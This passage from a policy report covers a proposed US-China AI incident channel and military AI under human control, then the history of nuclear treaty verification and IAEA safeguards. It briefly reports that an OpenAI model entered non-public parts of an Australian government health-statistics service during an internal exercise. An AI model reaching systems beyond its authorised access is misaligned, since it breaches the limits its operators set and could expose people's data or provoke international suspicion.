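The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference does little harm in an informal dialogue, but it could matter in a binding agreement. The usual meaning of "superintelligence" is much narrower, so a government could claim that an accident with an ordinary model was not covered.

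The dialogue's place among the agreements suggests that it carries little weight. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight items, just before the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. Xinhua also reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter more for AI in weapons than a dialogue run by trade officials.

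### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue more fully in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A direct channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contains no commitment to slow AI development.

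Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but far more general, and it does not mention weapons.

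Bessent left the scope unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. He also did not explain what involvement means. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved but exercises hardly any judgment.

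Under the weaker reading, neither military would have to change much. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to Frudd. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their opponents. He warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

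Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, declared in writing in Shenzhen that day that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Since they were willing to sign a general statement about nuclear weapons, the absence of a similar text on military AI suggests that they had not settled the wording, or that at least one of them did not want to be held to it.

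On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. KJZZ calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that he was under pressure over technology outages at home. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, put the next round of the dialogue on 27 November. The most useful outcome of such a round would be agreement on working rules for the incident channel.

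### What an incident channel needs

OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Australia is an American ally, but if a similar accident involved a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing might take the intrusion for an American spying operation.

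Before either government can send a warning, both need to agree on what counts as an incident. The definition has to settle whether the channel covers only accidents or also deliberate attacks by criminals, and whether it covers military systems as well as commercial ones. They then need a threshold for how serious an incident must be to report. Important messages will be lost among trivial ones if every attempted intrusion counts, but if only deaths or large losses do, the warning might arrive after the other side has begun to retaliate. The threshold also has to apply to companies, because a government cannot report an accident that the developer has not disclosed.

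Each country also needs named staff on duty around the clock who understand the technology and can reach senior officials quickly. Finally, the recipient must be required to acknowledge the message and respond within a fixed time, because a working telephone line is no use if one side chooses not to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

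Very few details of the channel were public in mid-November 2026. The two governments had announced that it was for AI incidents, and Bessent had spoken of serious incidents. Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, but Stan notes that the White House's summary of the summit does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would trigger a message or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. They may have settled some of these points privately.

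Vague rules make messages less believable, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a US intrusion was deliberate. Washington reports 60 per cent of its accidents, and would falsely report an accident after 25 per cent of deliberate attacks. If Beijing receives a report, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 9 per cent (0.05 out of 0.53). If Washington would lie as often as it reports real accidents, the chance would stay at 20 per cent.

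With the first set of numbers, hearing nothing also raises the estimated chance of an attack, from 20 to about 32 per cent (0.15 out of 0.47). A channel that people expect to work could therefore make a crisis worse if a company notices its own accident too late or not at all. Clear definitions and quick reporting by companies reduce this danger. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche similarly argues that without shared criteria for reporting and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

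### Confidence-building without limits

War on the Rocks argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, or voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, not arms control. They do not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. They are modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which President Obama used in 2016 to warn Putin about election interference.

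Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks argues that even a broken promise of this kind has some value, because a country that departs from expected behaviour gives its rivals an early warning. It also cautions that governments can come to treat the negotiations as an end in themselves.

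A working incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wants, but it would not affect the race to build AGI. Being first would be just as valuable, and accident reports would not shorten the delay that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because they do not show how fast a rival's models are improving. The planned exchange on testing could do more for safety if it helped developers in both countries find dangerous behaviour. Kyle Chan of Brookings, as summarised by EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but he expects distrust to make this difficult.

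Neither government has offered to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but a country could claim to meet that goal while developing AI at any speed. After Shenzhen, Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. Rules that seriously delayed the leading American companies could easily do so, since investors have valued those companies on the assumption that they will keep advancing.

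Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Bessent describes much the same policy when he says that human control of military AI has nothing to do with competition. China can join a channel for emergencies without giving anything up, but it has reason to resist a limit on frontier models that leaves the chip controls in place, since it would have to accept being behind.

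## What nuclear treaties achieved and how they were checked

China's position resembles that of the Soviet Union in 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put atomic energy under international control on terms that would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up. The Soviet Union refused. The two countries later reached agreements that required much less, and most of these limited things that each side could see and count.

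### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the American plan to a new United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. The officials and scientists who devised the idea doubted that inspectors alone could tell whether a country's plant was making material for power stations or for weapons. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, finding one run by a country would prove a violation.

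Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss how to check compliance. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans were still armed. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

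The commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether better terms could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan that would have stopped it, though Baruch's attack on the veto made his refusal easier to defend.

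### The missile gap

Without inspections, each side had to guess what the other was building. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to another continent. A year later American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

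In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first usable film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had many more.

The correction did not stop the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union was adding hundreds a year to catch up. That year Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense since 1961, said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

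### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a Soviet-era negotiator who thought that serious nuclear talks began because of the crisis. The quickest result was the hotline, a teleprinter link that the two governments agreed on in June 1963 and had working by the end of August. It limited no weapons, so it needed no verification. President Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 to explain that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged US ship.

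Talks on banning nuclear tests had begun in 1958 and stalled over inspections. A test in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground test may look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Early in 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying it feared. Neither came from a scientist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

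A calculation with invented numbers supports Daley's point. Suppose that seismographs recorded 100 doubtful events in a year, one of which was a secret test. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven visits a 7 per cent chance. If scientists could first rule out 86 of the events as earthquakes, the chances would rise to 21 and 50 per cent, so better seismology would have helped more than four extra visits.

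In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Baker notes that radioactive carbon in the atmosphere peaked at about that time. But the American and Soviet weapons programmes hardly slowed, and both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, with all the later ones underground.

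The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, followed only in 1996. It has never come into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Eight had not done so when Baker wrote, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. Its roughly 300 stations pick up shock waves and radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Very small explosions remain in dispute. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States accused China, at a conference in spring 2026, of conducting a prohibited test in 2020.

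### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to prevent this. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had the bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has no system for checking whether those five keep their promise.

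The superpowers could agree on the treaty because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. But countries with growing nuclear industries feared that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage. Baker reports that nuclear-armed states eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection.

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had a weapon. Baker cites a count of seven members that pursued nuclear weapons, but none acquired them while in the treaty. This is much better than Kennedy feared. It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused, because the countries most determined to have the bomb could stay out, and many that joined had American or Soviet protection.

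Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they last agreed on a final document in 2010, as Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the main obstacle was a sentence the United States insisted on, which said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that it occupied, and the United States blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

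These failures did not release any country from the treaty, but they damaged the promise of disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together in 2026 to remove specific arms-reduction commitments from the draft. The next review is due in 2031.

### SALT and satellite monitoring

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was close to matching the United States in long-range missiles, and both could photograph each other's bases from space. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines, leaving the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences against missiles.

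The Soviet Union rejected inspectors because it feared espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats called "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them. Missile silos are large concrete structures that take months to build, so each side could count them well by satellite, but neither could see how many warheads a missile carried.

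The 1972 agreement therefore did not limit warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed by adding them. By replacing a single-warhead missile with one that carried three, the United States could triple the number of warheads without digging a new silo. The Soviet Union soon did the same. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1972, including those in storage. The continually updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986.

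The launcher freeze was meant to last five years, but both sides kept to it after it expired. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed a successor, SALT II, in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the US Senate never approved the treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

### Inspectors at missile bases

In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up their land-based medium-range missiles. After years of deadlock, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted both the idea and inspections on Soviet soil. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

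Inspectors counted and measured missiles at the bases and watched their destruction. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, with a limit of 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. A total ban made checking easier, because a single banned missile would prove a violation. One Soviet factory still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned missile, so American monitors lived beside the factory and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Utah. Officials in Washington had demanded access almost anywhere, but when Moscow agreed to intrusive inspections, they began to worry about Soviet inspectors in American factories, and the United States asked for less access.

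The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. Under agreed counting rules, it limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed the treaty's entry into force until 1994. Both sides met the limits by December 2001, and the treaty expired in 2009.

New START, which took effect in February 2011, reduced the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The last limit made it harder for either side to keep spare launchers ready for a sudden expansion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Kristensen and colleagues estimate 1,670 deployed long-range warheads for the United States and 1,796 for Russia. Both estimates are above the old limit, but they don't prove that either country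 broke it, partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Every six months, each side gave the other a list of its forces, including where they were. It also notified the other when it moved, converted or destroyed a weapon. Each could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors learned how many warheads each missile was supposed to carry and then chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads with a soft cloth, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

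Opening one missile at a time can still deter cheating. If, for illustration, one missile in ten carried extra warheads, a single random check would have a 10 per cent chance of finding one, ten checks a 65 per cent chance, and 20 checks an 88 per cent chance. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, using nearly their full quotas. By early 2023 they had also sent more than 25,000 notifications.

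### How much time and access checking took

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, compares three groups of agreements: those meant to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons, those that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and the test bans. In each group, the strongest system of checks grew out of a weaker one. Washington and Moscow accepted monitoring by satellite in 1972, on-site inspections for medium-range missiles in 1988, and on-site inspections for their more important long-range missiles in 1995. Each step gave officials experience and made the next one less alarming.

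The time from a first serious proposal to working checks varied widely.

| Agreement | First proposed | Checks working | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | 1964 | 1972 | 8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1972 | 14 |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | 1988 | 7 |
| START | 1982 | 1995 | 13 |
| New START | 2009 | 2011 | 2 |
| Worldwide test monitoring | 1958 | 2006 | 48 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment. The count for SALT starts with an American proposal to freeze missile numbers, and the count for the NPT starts with an Irish proposal at the United Nations. The count for test monitoring runs from 1958, when experts from both blocs recommended a monitoring network, to the detection of North Korea's first test. New START was quick because it adapted a system that both militaries had used for 14 years.

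Some of the delay was political, but verification also needed research. Corona had a dozen failures before its first success. From 1959 the United States paid for a large seismology programme, including standard instruments at more than 100 stations around the world. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion at each country's test site, which helped settle an argument about how to estimate the size of a blast. The two countries brought a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons into force only after that, in 1990.

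The inspections were simpler than the research behind them. Inspectors mostly counted objects and used tape measures and scales. Hosts escorted them everywhere and examined their equipment. Under the INF Treaty, START and New START, inspectors visited only sites the host had declared, and satellites and spies had to find any others. START also banned the encryption of flight-test data, with up to 11 exceptions a year, so that each side could follow the other's new missiles.

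Even so, the militaries would accept only limited checks. START allowed either side to suspend nearly all of them in a crisis while it dispersed its forces to protect them. Daley explains such limits using work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. Inspections that reassure a rival may also show it where to strike, so governments often prefer no agreement to one with enough inspection to work. This was less of a problem for nuclear arsenals because a country could reveal where its missile silos were and still have submarines that nobody could find.

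### How much cheating there was

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system in each of his three groups. Earlier and weaker systems did fail, most seriously when the IAEA missed secret nuclear sites in Iraq and elsewhere. No one has credibly accused the United States or the Soviet Union or Russia of the worst violation of the limits both sides ratified, which would be keeping an arsenal far above the permitted size.

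There were smaller violations. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and withdrew from that treaty in 2019.

The INF case is the best test of whether monitoring can catch serious secret cheating. By Baker's account, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty about five years after the missile's development began and about two years before Russia finished testing it. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth as many medium-range missiles as the Soviet Union once had. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. The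 right to inspect under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States detected the violation through satellites and other intelligence. Detection did not save the treaty, because Russia denied the charge and kept the missile.

Baker acknowledges that some violations could have stayed secret. He thinks there were few, because a state that builds nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know. This argument is good for a country's first bomb, but weaker for a few hundred extra warheads in an arsenal of thousands. If there were few attempts to cheat, the record also cannot show how well the checks would have worked against a determined one. The checks may have deterred cheating, or neither side may have had much to gain from it.

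### The end of New START

President Putin suspended Russia's part in New START in February 2023 because of American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then did too. For the next three years each side had to estimate the other's forces from a distance. In its report on 2024, the US government said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the government's "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale breach.

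In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did too. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but did not take up the offer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty still had no successor in June, when SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's weapons, published *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised to hold talks, but their promise sets no limit on any weapon.

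Both countries have stored warheads that they could add to existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this could nearly double their deployed arsenals, though it thinks an increase that large is highly unlikely. Bombers could carry nuclear weapons again within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to American submarines would take many months, because each submarine would have to return to port.

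The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, 83 per cent fewer than at the peak. The total has kept falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. About 9,745 warheads are available to the world's armed forces, which SIPRI estimates is about 130 more than a year earlier.

### Did the treaties cause restraint?

Sceptics can argue that the treaties recorded decisions that governments had already made. SALT set limits close to what each side had built or was building, and the number of warheads then rose for 14 years. The deep cuts came when the Cold War ended. Kristensen and colleagues point out that officials often credit current or recent agreements for the fall, though most of it happened in the 1990s. In autumn 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through matching announcements,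 without a treaty or inspections. No treaty has limited the total number of warheads the two countries own.

A 2002 agreement to cut deployed warheads, which had no verification measures of its own, is the clearest case for the sceptics. American intelligence agencies said they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a large arsenal was expensive to maintain.

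Other evidence shows that the treaties changed what governments did. The missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty were in working order, and some were only a few years old. To comply with New START, the United States closed four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines, and Russia is thought to have removed warheads from some of its missiles. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million for reopening the tubes, to be spent only after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire. This suggests that New START held back at least some American plans, even though the United States deployed fewer warheads than the treaty allowed. In March 2023 it declared 1,419 deployed warheads, 131 below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

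The two explanations are compatible if the nuclear rivalry was an assurance game. In that case, the two governments first had to want restraint, and this depended more on relations between Moscow and Washington than on any treaty text. But a government that wanted fewer weapons still had to persuade its own generals and legislators that the other side was not secretly building more. Data exchanges and inspections provided evidence of this. On this view, the treaties deserve little credit for ending the Cold War build-up and more for making the later cuts safe enough to carry out.

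The actions of Washington and Moscow without New START will be further evidence of whether its limits mattered. If both stay near 1,550 deployed warheads for years, the treaty limit was probably a level that suited them anyway. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the United States, Russia and China as seeking larger deployed arsenals, which would suggest that the limits had mattered. But China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, so the United States might have wanted more weapons by now even if New START had survived.

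## How IAEA safeguards work and where they failed

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited finished weapons. The IAEA, the usual model for a proposed international AI agency, works at an earlier stage by checking the uranium and plutonium in countries' power stations and laboratories.

### An agency that promotes what it polices

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would store nuclear material and share it out for electricity, farming and medicine. The IAEA began work in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear energy and makes sure they do not use this help for military purposes. Unlike the authority in the Baruch Plan, it does not own the dangerous plants. Baker notes that its early inspections covered little more than research reactors. Inspections reached all of a country's nuclear facilities only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

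A country that learns to run reactors and handle spent fuel has also learned part of what a bomb programme needs, so helping countries develop nuclear power can make policing harder. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers that help to countries without nuclear weapons in return for admitting inspectors.

The agency's main legal power comes from the comprehensive safeguards agreement that each of these countries signs. The government must declare all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, keep accounts of the material, and let inspectors check them at agreed points. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it has hardly ever done so. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of these duties. The IAEA (2025) no longer draws any conclusion about countries that still use the original version of that protocol,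 because it can check so little there.

Since 1997 countries have also been able to sign a voluntary Additional Protocol. They then report on activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples. In countries that apply the protocol, the IAEA tries to reach a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material is in peaceful use and none is hidden. For 2025 it reached this conclusion for 75 countries and was still working on 63 others that had the protocol in force, according to the EU. Elsewhere it can vouch at most for the material that governments have declared.

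If inspectors find a serious problem, the agency's Director General reports it to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member countries, 13 of them chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two years. It can declare a country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, emphasise that the IAEA cannot punish the country beyond this, though its statute lets the Board withdraw the agency's assistance. Sanctions or military action are up to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

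### How much material is too much to lose

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that bombs and most reactors need. Enrichment raises the proportion to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Its timeliness goal for each material is how soon it aims to detect that a significant quantity has gone missing. The goal is shorter for material that a country could turn into a bomb quickly.

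| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

For uranium enriched to 60 per cent, one significant quantity is about 42 kg, because 60 per cent of 42 kg is 25 kg. Critics think the quantities are too large. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and skilled designers can use less.

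### When the accounts cannot settle the matter

Inspectors start with the material balance. For each plant and each accounting period, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

An imaginary plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium starts the year with 100 kg of it, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and has 114 kg left at the end. The material unaccounted for is 100 + 800 − 780 − 114, or 6 kg.

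That is three-quarters of a significant quantity, but it may not mean that anyone has taken plutonium. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and equipment, and every instrument has some error. Suppose the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 kg, about 1 per cent of what the plant receives in a year. Even if nobody takes anything, the accounts will be out by more than 8 kg in about one year in three.

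If inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they should raise the alarm when more than about 13 kg of plutonium is unaccounted for. Someone who took 8 kg would then set off the alarm only 26 per cent of the time. A thief would have to take about 26 kg, more than three significant quantities, for the chance of detection to reach 95 per cent. The problem is worse at larger plants. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and 1 per cent of that is 80 kg.

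Balancing the accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft. The imaginary plant receives about 67 kg a month, so a 1 per cent error is less than 0.7 kg and a missing 8 kg would be obvious (ignoring errors in measuring the stock). But a thief could take two-thirds of a kilogram every month and still have 8 kg by the end of the year. More weighing may not help, because a scale that reads slightly low will do so every time.

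Inspectors therefore also check whether anything has moved. They seal containers they have measured, and if a seal is unbroken, they do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras record the places where material could leave. Inspectors compare the plant with its declared design to look for undeclared pipes or rooms.

Inspectors measure a random sample of the items they have not sealed. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and someone has emptied four of them, taking 8 kg. Inspectors who measure 64 cans have about an even chance of finding an empty one, and they need to measure about 175 for a 90 per cent chance. A thief could instead take the same 8 kg by removing 20 grams, or 1 per cent, from every can. To detect that, inspectors make very precise measurements of a few cans as well as quick checks of many.

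### Staff and money

The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and smaller locations in 2024. That averages a little over two per location, but the agency visits the most sensitive plants far more often. It employs about 2,500 people, fewer than 300 of them inspectors. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, of which roughly €150 million goes to safeguards, or about €115,000 per location.

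Closer checking costs more. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying Iran's Additional Protocol and checking its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year, with €4.6 million of that from voluntary contributions. The agency now decides how much to inspect partly by looking at each country as a whole, and by the end of 2018 it had drawn up plans on this basis for 130 countries (IAEA, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018*, 2019).

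### Iraq and the sites nobody had declared

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found it all there. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq was also building large plants elsewhere to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method that most experts thought obsolete.

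After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying away the enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also planned to make a bomb quickly from its declared reactor fuel. It could have removed the fuel between inspections, which were then about six months apart, but the wartime bombing stopped the plan.

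The accounts were correct, but they covered only what Iraq had chosen to declare. The IAEA then confirmed that it could demand special inspections at undeclared sites and began to use tips from national intelligence agencies. It also began requiring countries to submit the design of a new plant as soon as the government decides to build it. The old rule normally required the design 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

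Even after these changes, the agency depended on outsiders for information. It learned about a secret Syrian reactor only after Israel bombed the site in 2007. Governments may also be wrong or ignore what inspectors find. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and that documents about a uranium purchase in Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded two weeks later and found no such programme.

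### North Korea and the limits of detection

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated on one occasion in 1990.

Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium, about 5 per cent of it in the first year. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations over at least three years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from it, so there was probably more plutonium somewhere. American intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

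In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only urged it to cooperate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, but in 1994 it removed fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made.

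Later that year North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 when Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The freeze held back its plutonium production for eight years, but inspectors could not stop the country from leaving the treaty.

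South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Because it cooperated, the IAEA could compare years of operating records with the remaining uranium to check that the country had declared all of it. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors proved that the declaration was false but could not establish how much nuclear material the country had.

### Iran before and after the strikes

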